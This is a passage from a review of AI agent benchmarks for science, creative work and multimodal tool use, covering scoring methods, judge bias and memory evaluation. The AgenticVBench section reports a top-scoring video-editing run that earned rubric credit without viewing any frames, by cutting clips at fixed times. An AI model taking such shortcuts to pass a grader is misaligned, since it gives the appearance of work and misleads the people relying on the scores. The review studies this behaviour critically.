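Comparing the two papers directly understates the progress. Asta Panda scored 68.2% in the 2025 paper but 56.5% on the 2026 leaderboard, and Ai2's two other leading agents dropped by about nine and ten points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than the 2025 paper, now grades every entry, so the change of judge probably explains the lower scores. Qiushi Engine therefore leads Asta Panda by about 25 points, rather than the 13 suggested by the two papers.

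The agent lost most of its points on thoroughness. In 16 of the 40 studies it failed an item on repeated runs or statistical support, and in eight it missed an analysis that removes or varies one component at a time. Li and colleagues think these tasks come late in a study, when the agent has used up much of its budget. In other cases, a single problem caused several failures. A study on extracting medication details from clinical text required GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, but the agent had access to neither and lost six of the 13 rubric items. In another study it stopped after 13 steps without earning credit for measuring accuracy.

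It is unclear which part of the system produced the gain. Qiushi Engine differs from the other entries in its model, scaffold and tools, and it did not run in AstaBench's standard environment. A person also chose one of four modes, such as "Coding" or "Discovery", for each study. Scores were similar across the modes, but this still differs from running one unchanged agent on all 40 studies.

The rubric measures whether the agent did the work, but a complete study can still be poor. R&D World describes agents that had six days and $3,000 for each research run. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and their papers scored "reject" or "strong reject".

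### Requests from working scientists

An E2E-Bench-Hard problem specifies the hypothesis, the conditions to compare and how to measure the result. Scientists who use an agent are often much less precise. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such requests. It started with 200 random sessions from K-Dense Web, a commercial agent for scientists, and kept the 178 whose first message all nine models in the study were willing and able to work on. The models received these messages word for word, along with any attached files, which 70% of the messages had. All nine used the same simple scaffold, without K-Dense's own databases or scientific skills.

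These requests have no reference answers, so three models judged each run on eight criteria after opening the files it produced. A score of 8 out of 10 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average, 8.04, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 7.62.

The order of the top two is uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the judges. It scored Claude Opus 5 about 1.8 points lower than the other two judges did, who both ranked Claude Opus 5 first. The most lenient judge considered 48.9% of the runs fully successful and the strictest only 22.2%, although they ranked the models in almost the same order. K-Bench is therefore better at comparing models than at showing how close any of them is to satisfying scientists.

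Every model scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22. The most common fault was overclaiming, which the judges flagged in 31.4% of their assessments. Almost half of the runs (47.9%) left no file. Some requests need only a written answer, but the runs that left no file also scored lower on average, at 5.26 against 6.68 for the others.

The scientific field made little difference to scores, which averaged between 5.9 and 6.1 in each of the four fields, from clinical research to engineering. The form of the request mattered much more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.8 points lower on the longest quarter of messages than on the shortest, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, the weakest model, scored 3.4 points lower. Attached files lowered the scores of the weaker models by 1.3 to 1.5 points but made almost no difference to the strongest. An agent that does well on short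 biology questions may therefore have more trouble with a long biology request than with a short chemistry one. However, averages for such broad fields could hide differences between specialities, and Koch found that scores on BixBench3 varied by area of biology.

Overall averages can also hide complementary strengths. When the same judge compared the two leading models on the same K-Bench request, Claude Opus 5 won 73% of the decisive comparisons on tool use but 23% on scientific accuracy. On BixBench3, GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 were within 0.02 of each other overall, but on a task about gene activity in fruit flies, GLM 5.2 scored 0.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.25.

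K-Bench's published results are from August 2026 and include no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 model. BixBench3 has newer results. GPT-5.6 Sol led that benchmark in August with 0.48. Edison Scientific, the company behind it, now lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 0.523 and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 0.515 on its leaderboard. The best agents reproduce about half of the required outputs. Some of the remaining failures may be valid work, because the grading program compares each file with the published version and can reject a sound alternative. The tasks prescribe the methods partly to reduce this problem.

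### Memory and training on scientific tasks

Few of these results provide evidence about memory methods or curricula. K-Bench and BixBench3 compare backbone models, and AstaBench compares complete agents. None of the three reports results for the same agent with and without experience from other tasks.

Qiushi Engine has a memory called Meta-Trace. After each substantial step, it records what the agent learned, what remains unresolved and what to do next, and the agent can consult these notes in later steps. Li and colleagues did not run the agent without Meta-Trace, so its effect on the 81.6% score is unknown. They also describe it as a record of one long study, which differs from a memory that carries lessons between studies. Other studies provide more direct tests. Kim and colleagues found that memory improved performance on ReplicationBench, in which agents reproduce published research,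 and other researchers have trained agents in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory.

Qiushi Engine's failures suggest how a memory method could raise a scientific score without making the agent better at science in general. A stored reminder to repeat every experiment with several random seeds could help in many of the 16 studies where the agent lost points on repeated runs or statistics. The reminder is good scientific advice and might well improve an answer to a K-Bench request that involves an experiment. On BixBench3, where a program compares the agent's files with published ones, it would probably add little and could use up time the agent needs for later stages.

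## Creative benchmarks and how they are judged

Most creative tasks lack a known result that a grader can compare with the agent's answer, as many scientific tasks have. Two posters for the same concert can look nothing alike and both be good, and designers may disagree about which is better. Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, asked professionals to rate AI-generated work. One thought an advertising image resembled luxury fashion photography, while another thought the same image looked cheap. Creative benchmarks therefore rely on judgments or indirect measures of quality, and the choice between them can change which agent scores higher.

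### Ratings, preferences, rubrics and novelty scores

People who rate creative work often disagree, as Singla, Ravichander and colleagues note in *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2026). Averaging over many raters helps. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, had 12 crowd workers rate each drawing in their study. Individual raters agreed only weakly about creativity, at 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

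k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and k = 12, this gives 0.80, which matches the figure reported for the 12 ratings combined. Another group of 12 people would therefore probably produce similar averages, even though any two of them might disagree.

For choices between two pieces, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a strength βᵢ such that:

P(i beats j) = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

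When a language model compares two pieces, its choice may depend on which it sees first. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, had a model judge every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts conflicted, they recorded a tie, which counts as half a win for each side. In one set of 300 comparisons, 68 ended in ties. Some of those pairs may have been equally good, so the number doesn't measure the order bias. Pairwise scores are also relative. Li and colleagues rescaled theirs so that the best system gets 100 and the worst gets 0, and a system that scores 0 may still do decent work.

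A language model that applies a rubric to each piece separately may be biased towards writing by other models. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) describes ratings of 718 short stories written by people, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Human raters gave the human and GPT-4 stories almost the same average, 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. A GPT judge gave the human stories 3.09 and the GPT-4 stories 3.92. Adding more judges may not solve this, because several judges can share a blind spot, as *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

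Statistical measures of novelty don't need a judge. Some calculate how much the ideas in a response differ in meaning, and others calculate how much of its wording already appears on the web. But unusual wording is not always creative, and Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender note that the measures based on web text diverge from experts' judgments.

Even a scorer trained on human ratings can misjudge work unlike its training data. AuDrA learned to predict human creativity ratings of drawings made by people. On drawings by AI agents, its scores mostly followed the amount of ink, with a correlation of 0.86. Of 14 models, Claude Opus 5 used by far the most ink and received the highest average score from AuDrA, but human raters ranked it eighth.

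### How far professionals agree

Hopkins and colleagues wanted to separate differences in taste from faults that most professionals would recognise. Their benchmark has 95 prompts in five domains: landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos. The prompts follow three stages of a project. In ideation the model proposes a direction, in mockup it develops one, and in refinement it makes specific edits. Four models responded to each prompt, and 28 professionals assessed the outputs for 93 of the prompts. They compared the outputs in pairs and rated each one for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked.

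How much reviewers agreed depended on the domain and the stage. Hopkins and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 0 when reviewers' rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. For advertising images, W rose from 0.35 in ideation to 0.55 in refinement. The share of comments about typography also grew, from 3% to about 34%, and reviewers can easily agree on faults such as unreadable text. For landing pages, W fell from 0.48 to 0.33. By the refinement stage, all four models produced working pages that received similar ratings, and reviewers increasingly explained their choices by personal preference. The low agreement may reflect weak preferences rather than strong differences in taste, since reviewers who barely care which of four similar pages wins will also rank them differently.

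The leading model often changed between stages. Veo 3.1 won 61% of its product-video comparisons in ideation but 39% in refinement, where reviewers complained that it added new elements instead of making the requested edits. Some of these changes may be due to chance. The four models' ratings differed significantly in every domain in ideation, but not for landing pages, desktop apps or product videos in the two later stages.

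The ranking of models can also depend on how wins are counted. For brand images in ideation, GPT Image 1.5 won 63% of its pairwise comparisons and Gemini 3 Pro Image won 49%. On a second measure, Gemini led by 38% to 33%. That measure adds up to 100% across the four models, so it is probably the share of first places. If so, Gemini's images were more often a reviewer's favourite but won a smaller share of their pairwise comparisons. A method that made an agent's designs bolder could raise one measure and lower the other.

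### A single creativity factor across 83 models

If creativity is a single ability, a method that improves an agent's stories might also improve its jokes or its scientific ideas. Beaty and colleagues looked for such an ability by combining published creativity tests into AGC-Bench. They identified 497 benchmarks in the literature and prepared 78 datasets to run under common rules. They analysed 67 of these, nearly all text-only, in six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and engineering, stories, figurative language and humour. One task is to name ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning. Another is to work out how to open a jammed desk drawer with household objects such as a coaster, a paint roller and an ice cube tray.

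The study tested 83 models on up to 50 items from each dataset. The items were prompts to a model rather than tasks for an agent with tools. In a factor analysis, which looks for common dimensions behind several sets of scores, one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance across the six domains. A model that does well at humour therefore usually does well at scientific ideas too.

To check whether this factor was just reasoning ability, Beaty and colleagues gave the models 500 letter puzzles with scrambled alphabets, so that the models had to work out a rule rather than recall one. They then removed the part of each creativity score that the puzzle results could predict. One factor still accounted for 76.8% of the remaining variance, so it is more than skill at these puzzles. It could still largely reflect general capability, because the check did not control for what the Artificial Analysis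 Intelligence Index measures. That index combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and overall creativity scores correlated more strongly with it (0.77) than with the puzzles (0.55).

The judges may also explain the general factor. For 24 of the datasets, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers, with two of the three scoring each one. Beaty and colleagues corrected for how strict each judge was, but this can't remove a bias that all three share. If they all give higher scores to polished prose, a model that writes that way would score well on stories, metaphors and jokes. A general factor could then appear even if the model's creativity varied between tasks.

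The model judges may have strengthened the factor, but they did not create it, because one factor still accounts for 73.6% of the variance on the tests scored by formula, compared with 85.5% on the model-judged tests. It is hard to tell how much the judges added, because the two groups contain different tests. Some of the formulas also reward overlap with a reference text, which is a doubtful measure of creativity.

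Another definition of creativity gives a rather different ranking. Beaty and colleagues also scored 80 of the models on five tasks by the novelty and diversity of their answers. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the AGC-Bench ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last, and the small model Ministral 8B rose from 69th to third.

### Uneven rankings for slides and apps

Agents that make finished products can rank very differently from one product to another. Wang and colleagues reviewed 230 systems and 29 benchmarks for making artifacts such as slides, videos and software. They illustrate these differences with Design Arena, a public leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons. In its ranking of agents on 19 August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was at the 87.5th percentile for slides and the 34.2nd for mobile apps. Kimi K3 was at or near the top for both, but at the 54.3rd percentile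 for native Android apps.

These percentiles are positions among competitors, not task scores. For each task, Wang and colleagues ranked the entries with at least 100 battles and set the lowest at 0 and the highest at 100. About two-thirds of the other eligible entries therefore ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol for mobile apps, but its apps may still have been good. If many entries are close in quality, a small difference can move an agent far down the ranking.

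A strong general factor is compatible with this unevenness. The factor describes 83 models of widely varying ability, and the best of them can still rank differently across domains. Within AGC-Bench, Kimi K2.5 came first in problem solving but was outside the top five in every other domain. The scaffold may also contribute to the unevenness. Results were more even in Design Arena's separate ranking of models, where Kimi K3 was in the top percentile on all five tasks. However, the two rankings cover different tasks, so the scaffold is only one possible reason for the difference.

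### AgenticVBench and video editing

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticVBench*, tested agents on 100 video post-production tasks that they developed with 20 industry experts.

| Task family | Tasks | What the agent does | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 18 | Chooses clips that match a storyboard | Share of correct clips, adjusted for guessing |
| Repair | 18 | Finds and fixes a fault in a video | Comparison with the faulty and correct versions |
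| Sequencing | 28 | Puts shuffled clips back in order | Comparison with the original order |
| Repurpose | 36 | Turns a long video into a trailer, recap or other short video | About 30 yes-or-no rubric items |

Only the Repurpose tasks are fully open-ended. To make their grading repeatable, the experts rewrote or removed any rubric item that depended on taste in choosing between two plausible edits. Agreement on the remaining items was 96% to 98%, partly because the team also revised or dropped items that graders disagreed on. The rubric therefore measures whether an edit is competent and largely omits the differences in taste that Hopkins and colleagues set out to record.

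The best of 20 combinations of model and scaffold scored about 31% overall. On Repurpose, the best agent scored 0.30 and human editors, recruited from university film programmes, scored 0.95. On Assembly, the scores were 0.38 and 0.81. Agents had 30 minutes per task, although the tasks take people between half an hour and a week. In 83% of the failed Repurpose runs that Cao and colleagues classified, the agent lost track of the long source material, typically using up its budget on transcripts or still frames before it began to edit. The limits on each run therefore probably explain part of the gap between agents and editors. The models also predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so these scores don't show what the newest agents can do.

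Which scaffold worked better depended on the kind of editing. On Assembly, GPT-5.5 scored 38% with OpenAI's Codex scaffold and 18% with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, but OpenClaw did better on Sequencing. OpenClaw passes images to a separate model, which may help the main model focus on the story but gives it less visual detail.

An agent can also score well on the rubric while skipping most of the work. In the highest-scoring Repurpose run, Gemini 3.1 Pro made a one-minute recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy, without looking at any of its frames. It wrote the narration from the client's brief and cut clips from the film at fixed times, and the run cost about $0.20. An agent that learned this shortcut could raise its Repurpose score but would gain nothing on Sequencing, where it has to work out what happens in each clip.

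### PainterBench and unfamiliar drawing tools

Language models can draw by writing code in formats such as SVG, which they have probably seen in training. PainterBench tests whether they are still creative when they have to draw another way. The agent receives a canvas with a shape it cannot erase, such as a loose stroke or the outline of a pair of scissors, and must turn it into the most original drawing it can. It has 14 tools, most of which place lines, circles or other shapes at given coordinates. It sees the canvas after each turn and decides when to stop.

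Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender ran 14 models five times on each of 30 starting shapes, which produced 2,100 drawings. Raters also judged 300 human drawings from an earlier study. They were not told that any of the drawings came from machines. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Who drew | Creativity | Recognisability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| All 14 models | 0.56 | 0.45 |
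| GPT-6 Astra | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.33 |

On average, the models' drawings were more creative than people's but harder to recognise. GPT-6 Astra did better than people on both measures. The comparison is not exact because the people worked from different starting shapes.

Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender tested the effect of the drawing tools more directly by comparing them with SVG. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.68 for creativity when it could write SVG and 0.61 with the drawing tools, so it kept most of its creativity. They made this comparison with only one model, so other models may lose more or less.

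PainterBench also shows why a correlation across models is weak evidence about how to improve one of them. Across all 2,100 drawings, the number of drawing operations per turn correlated at 0.59 with rated creativity. Among drawings by the same model, the average correlation was only 0.06. Better models tend to use more operations per turn, but making a given model use more would probably not help it. Similarly, AGC-Bench's general factor doesn't show that training a model to write better stories would make it funnier.

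Ratings of single drawings also don't measure how often a model repeats itself. GPT-5.6 Luna used the word "cosmic" in the titles of 92 of its 150 drawings, Mistral Large 3 drew a robot in 75, and GPT-6 Astra drew a snail in 36. Someone who sees only one of the snails may find it more original than someone who sees all 36.

### Skills, instructions and stored experience

None of these four benchmarks compares the same agent with and without experience from earlier tasks, so their results can't show whether a memory method or a curriculum helps with creative work. The pairwise study by Li and colleagues comes closer because it tests skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can load. But the skills came from public collections, not from the agent's own experience.

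The study has 30 tasks, including documents, animations, visual designs and web pages. Li and colleagues compared five systems, including Claude Code with a pool of 200 skills and Claude Code without any. Against the other four systems, the version with skills won 13 of its 24 comparisons on video and three of 24 on visual design. The version without skills won five on video and two on visual design. Access to the skills therefore seems to have helped much more with video than with visual design.

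Li and colleagues' own system, AgentSkillOS, chooses skills and plans how to combine them. Its best version won 17 of its 24 comparisons on visual design and lost none. However, it used the stronger model Claude Opus 4.5 for planning, while the plain Claude Code agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, so the planning method may not explain the whole advantage. The tasks also favoured the skills, because experts selected good skills and then wrote tasks around them. The results show suitable skills can help with the work they were chosen for, which is closer to a held-in gain than to transfer.

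A test of memory on creative tasks would also need a control in which the model gets a simple instruction instead of memory. When Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender told GPT-5.6 Luna that a viewer should be able to identify what it had drawn, its recognisability score rose from 0.35 to 0.52. Beaty and colleagues found that asking models to "be creative" rather than "be effective" raised their novelty and diversity scores about four times as much as turning on reasoning did, although they tested the two changes on different sets of models. A memory store that happened to contain such an instruction could produce a similar gain even if it held no useful experience.

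Memory could also make an agent more repetitive. If GPT-6 Astra stored its highest-rated drawings and consulted them before each new one, it might draw even more snails, and its average rating could still rise. Singla and colleagues note that training after pretraining also typically makes a model's outputs less varied, though it improves accuracy. Some researchers have tried to counter this by rewarding models for several aspects of creativity during training, which leaves the choice and order of tasks unchanged. To detect a loss of variety, a benchmark would have to compare an agent's outputs with one another as well as rate each one.

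## Multimodal benchmarks and the part played by perception

An agent can do many of the tasks in the earlier sections from text alone. In τ-bench's customer-service tasks, for instance, order numbers and prices reach the agent as text, so it can copy them exactly. An agent that works from photographs, screenshots or recordings has to extract such facts itself, and a mistake there carries into every later step.

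When an agent misreads an image, later steps in the task may not reveal the mistake. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude 4.5 Opus had to copy a chip's part number from a dense screenshot into a note. It checked the project folder, found the right tool and created the note, but wrote `xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e` instead of `xcku3p-ffva676-1-e`. The note-taking tool reported success, and the agent never checked the number against the screenshot. If the part number had arrived as text, the same actions would probably have completed the task, so a high score on a text benchmark can't show whether an agent has this weakness.

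### A bookshop window in 13 tool calls

Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTVISTA*, include a task based on a photograph of a bookshop window. The display supports a group called Authors United and contains portraits of writers who have appeared at the shop. Among the writers who are clearly visible, the agent must find the one whose book spent the most weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list while the group was most active. The answer is Donna Tartt, whose novel *The Goldfinch* spent 39 weeks there. Gemini 3 Pro made 13 tool calls:

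- **Calls 1 and 2:** It found and opened a local article about the display, but the article didn't reliably list the writers in the photograph.
- **Call 3:** It tried to extract names from the photograph with text recognition, which gave incomplete results.
- **Call 4:** It cropped the window into smaller pictures but did not recognise Tartt.
- **Calls 5 to 9:** It searched the web for images that matched the crops and found nothing useful.
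- **Calls 10 to 13:** It guessed which writers were in the window and compared how long their books had been bestsellers.

It answered Anthony Doerr's *All the Light We Cannot See* with about 84 weeks. The last four calls could not correct the error because they compared the wrong set of writers.

Su and colleagues classify this run as a visual misidentification, but the agent also made a poor decision after call 9, when it continued with guesses although it had not identified the writers. Assigning a single cause to a failed run requires choosing between such errors, and that choice affects the evidence for the claim that perception is what holds these agents back.

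### Four benchmarks and their scores

Two other benchmarks test different mixtures of perception and action. *VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives models images that are often hazy, dark or rotated, along with operations for repairing and measuring them. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds audio and video.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent does | Tools | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
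| MM-ToolSandBox | 258 | Carries out a user's requests, which come with photos, charts or screenshots | 511 | Claude 4.5 Opus, 48.8% |
| AgentVista | 209 | Answers questions that need both visual details and outside information | 4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 27.3% |
| VTC-Bench | 680 | Answers questions by processing an image in several steps | 32 | Gemini 3 Pro, 51.2% |
| TOBench | 100 | Handles service requests and makes slides, images and other media | 324 | Qwen3.5-Plus, 41.0% |

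All of these models are older than GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the scores are for agents from early 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

The scores also can't be compared. Most VTC-Bench questions are multiple choice, so a model can earn some points by guessing, whereas TOBench counts a task as solved only if the result passes every check. People solved 94% of TOBench's tasks under that rule.

Each task in Apple's MM-ToolSandBox has three to six images and two to five rounds of conversation with a simulated user, who may change the goal halfway through or misdescribe a picture. The agent has to search 511 tools for the ones it needs. A Claude model then judges the agent on five criteria, including whether it had any unintended effects and whether its information was accurate, and the agent must pass all five. The judge is strict, passing 34 runs in a sample of 100, while most of the human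 experts passed 44.

Of the 12 models, Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest and Qwen 3.5-4B lowest, at 11.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was just behind Claude 4.5 Opus, at 48.1%. The order of the top two is uncertain, partly because Ma and colleagues used Claude 4.5 Opus, with the answers supplied, to check that each task was solvable. They acknowledge that this may favour Claude models.

Partial credit can hide misreadings. A second measure scores how closely the final state of the simulated apps matches the expected one, so a note with one wrong name can still score highly. GPT-5.4 beat Claude 4.5 Opus on this measure, 0.865 to 0.848, but fully completed only 41.5% of the tasks. About half of the runs in which either model scored at least 0.8 on this measure still failed.

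Success rates also vary with the kind of image. Claude 4.5 Opus completed 55.4% of the tasks with documents, charts or tables but 37.2% of those with software screenshots, while GLM 4.6V completed 25.6% and 2.3%. Only 43 tasks contain screenshots, but they were the hardest group for five of the six models compared. The exception was Claude 4.5 Opus, which did slightly worse, at 33.8%, on tasks with photographs that contain little text. A method that improves an agent's work with charts may therefore do little for an agent that operates software.

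### What tools add to what a model sees

Agents can use tools to enlarge details they can't make out or look up objects they don't recognise. Su and colleagues measured how much this helps by running two models on AgentVista with different sets of tools.

| Tools available | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| Image processing only | 20.1% | 17.2% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 13.4% |
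| All | 27.3% | 17.7% |

Gemini gained mostly from search, while Claude gained only from image processing. One percentage point is about two of the 209 tasks, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Still, a stored lesson such as "crop the image before you search" might help one of these models much more than the other.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.4% overall on VTC-Bench without tools and 51.2% when it called them by writing code. With tools, its score rose from 54% to 74% on reading degraded text but fell from 42% to 36% on counting objects. Several open-weight models, including the largest Qwen3-VL model without extended reasoning, scored lower overall with tools than without them.

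GPT-5.2 made an average of 13.2 tool calls per problem, but only 17% of them contributed to its answer. Gemini 3 Flash made 1.9 calls per problem and scored ten points higher. It scored 50.7% with tools and 46.5% without them, so for most of the questions it got right, it could find the answer by looking at the image directly.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests perception in a simpler setting. Its 544 questions, some with images, are easy for people and come in 136 families of four similar questions. The 18 models in the study could solve nearly all the questions when given several tries. But a model that answered a question correctly once often failed on another try or on a slightly different version.

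Occasional misreadings add up over a long task, just as failed steps do in a scientific study. If an agent had an independent 97% chance of reading each image correctly, it would read 20 images without a mistake only 54% of the time.

The models were least consistent in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning time did little to help. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses across models.

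Both exams test models on questions rather than agents on long tasks. Their results show that good models still misread images, but not how often a misreading makes an agent fail a task. An agent may still succeed if it gets a second look at the image or does not need the detail it misread.

### Perception, tool choice and keeping track

Ma and colleagues argue that perception is the main limit on capable agents. They sorted Claude 4.5 Opus's 132 failures by which of the judge's criteria the agent had missed.

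| Type of failure | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the main action with wrong information | 70 | 53.0% |
| Did not complete the main action | 31 | 23.5% |
| Missed a specific instruction | 19 | 14.4% |
| Had unintended effects | 12 | 9.1% |

They interpret the first row as perception errors. They looked more closely at those 70 runs and found that 29 involved a misidentified object and 16 involved misread text. So 45 failures, or about a third of the total, are clearly visual. The other 25 may include different errors, such as a wrong calculation, because the criterion covers any incorrect information.

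These counts set an upper limit on the gain from better perception. If the agent had succeeded in all 70 runs, its score would have risen from 48.8% to 76.0%. Fixing only the 45 clearly visual failures would have raised it to 66.3%, and fixing only the 31 failures to complete the main action would have raised it to 60.9%.

Perception accounts for a larger share of failures in stronger models, mainly because these models fail far less often in other ways. Failure to complete the main action made up 51% of Qwen 3.5-4B's failures but 30% of those of the larger Qwen 3.5-27B, for which wrong information was the most common cause at 51%. The number of uncompleted actions fell from about 116 for Qwen 3.5-4B to about 50 for Qwen 3.5-27B, and Claude 4.5 Opus had 31. Wrong information fell less, from about 86 cases for Qwen 3.5-27B to 70 for Claude 4.5 Opus.

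On AgentVista, visual misidentification was also the most common error for all four models that Su and colleagues examined, ahead of invented facts. A language model gave each failed run a single error label, so these labels share the weakness of the bookshop example. Elsewhere in the paper, Su and colleagues argue that the main bottleneck is long tool use and keeping track of constraints. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Pro solved 36.8% of the tasks with several images but 23.7% of those with one, so extra images were evidently not the difficulty. But they explain this result by saying that extra views often reveal details missing from a single photograph. If so, the result is at least as good evidence that perception is the main bottleneck.

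TOBench gives the best evidence that tool use is the bottleneck. Liu, Dong and colleagues classified failures by hand and found that the most widespread problem was using the wrong tools or parameters. Perception errors became the main problem only once an agent could use the tools reliably, which fits the pattern across model sizes in MM-ToolSandBox. Many agents also failed to check their own work. One made a slide deck and stopped without looking at the rendered slides, in which elements overlapped. Another didn't match a speech transcript to the right moment in a video, so it submitted the wrong frame as evidence.

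Zhu and colleagues tested tool choice more directly by telling three models which tools each VTC-Bench problem required, and scores rose only a little. The researchers conclude that the models struggle to combine tools into a working sequence, but a model that misreads the image would also gain little from a list of the right tools. Choosing tools doesn't seem to be the main obstacle in MM-ToolSandBox either. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus found 87% and 88% of the expected tools, yet their success rates differed by 15 points.

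Losing track of earlier material is harder to rule out. In MM-ToolSandBox, success was nearly 20 points lower when the user sent all the images at the start rather than one by one. In the first case, an agent may have to return to an image after dozens of tool calls. The video-editing agents that Cao and colleagues tested had a similar problem with long source material. When the final answer contains a wrong detail, the judge's criteria don't show whether the agent misread an image or read it correctly and later confused it with another.

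Perception was therefore the largest known source of failure for the strongest models in MM-ToolSandBox and AgentVista, but nobody has shown that it is the main limit on agents' performance in general. Ma and colleagues concede that their claim rests on the judge's verdicts rather than a controlled experiment. One such experiment would give the same agent an accurate written description of every image and change nothing else. Any rise in its score would measure how much misreading the images had lowered it.

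### Memory and curricula on visual tasks

If perception causes many of the failures, a memory of written lessons may help less on visual tasks than on text tasks. A lesson about which app to open could prevent a failed action, but it would not make small print easier to read. The agent could still learn from a different lesson to enlarge part numbers and check them twice.

*Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) surveys benchmarks that test whether visual agents improve with experience. For agents that operate phones, the survey *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026) describes MemGUI-Bench as the broadest direct test of memory. It has 128 tasks in 26 Android apps, and about 90% of them explicitly require the agent to remember something. An agent gets up to three attempts at each task, with the phone in the same state at the start of each attempt. Success on the first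 attempt reflects how well the agent retains information within a task, such as a price it saw in another app. The rise in success over later attempts is meant to show whether it learns from one session to the next.

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) compares 11 agents, of which only Agent-S2 and Mobile-Agent-E have long-term memory. The table gives the results for Mobile-Agent-E and two agents without long-term memory. The numbers of tasks are calculated from the percentages.

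| Agent | Long-term memory | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% (7 tasks) | 10.2% (13 tasks) |
| GUI-Owl-7B | No | 6.2% (8 tasks) | 10.2% (13 tasks) |
| Mobile-Agent-V2 | No | 3.1% (4 tasks) | 3.9% (5 tasks) |

Mobile-Agent-E almost doubled its score, but much of the rise could come from having more tries rather than from learning. GUI-Owl-7B, which had no long-term memory, solved five more tasks with its extra attempts, only one fewer than Mobile-Agent-E. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to rerun Mobile-Agent-E and empty its memory after each attempt. Even if memory clearly helped, the comparison would show only that the agent gets better at a task it has already tried, which is weaker than any of the four claims about generalisation.

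Testing an agent in other apps would come closer to measuring transfer. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) uses a second benchmark, MobileWorld, with 117 tasks in apps that MemGUI-Bench does not include. The agent gets only one attempt at each task, so this tests how well it manages information within a task in unfamiliar apps, but not whether lessons from earlier tasks help there.

SEAR, a robotics benchmark, controls better for extra tries. According to Chen and colleagues, it compares agents that reuse stored skills and memories with agents that have no such store, and also with agents that spend the same amount of time on fresh restarts. If a method beats only the agents without a store, its gain may come from the extra time.

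Tests of training curricula measure success in different ways. The Procgen Curriculum Suite trains agents that see only the pixels of 16 video games. It compares a curriculum that adapts to the agent's results with a random choice of tasks, and records both success on the target tasks and how much training the agent needs to reach a set level. An adaptive curriculum could shorten training without producing a better final agent. Embodied-CLBench tests generalisation more directly, because it measures whether skills learned on simpler tasks help an agent with combinations it has not seen.

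SimWorld Studio makes navigation tasks harder once an agent's success rate passes a threshold. The survey reports that agents trained this way did better than agents trained at a fixed difficulty. It also reports that AgentCanvas, which revises an agent's workflow based on its results in a simulator, produced some findings that reversed on held-out tests.

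## Correlations between benchmark scores across models

Leaderboards publish scores for hundreds of models on dozens of benchmarks, so researchers can easily check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. They usually do. However, this correlation comes from comparing different models, so it does not show that changing a single agent, for example by adding a memory method or a curriculum, will improve its scores on other benchmarks when it improves its score on one.

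### A worked example

The analysis starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In this invented example, the number in brackets is the model's rank on that benchmark.

| Model | Software repair | Web tasks | Chart reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (1) | 55% (2) | 62% (3) |
| B | 65% (2) | 50% (3) | 74% (1) |
| C | 60% (3) | 61% (1) | 68% (2) |
| D | 40% (4) | 30% (4) | 45% (4) |
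| E | 20% (5) | 15% (5) | 30% (5) |

The rank correlation between two columns, ρ, is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

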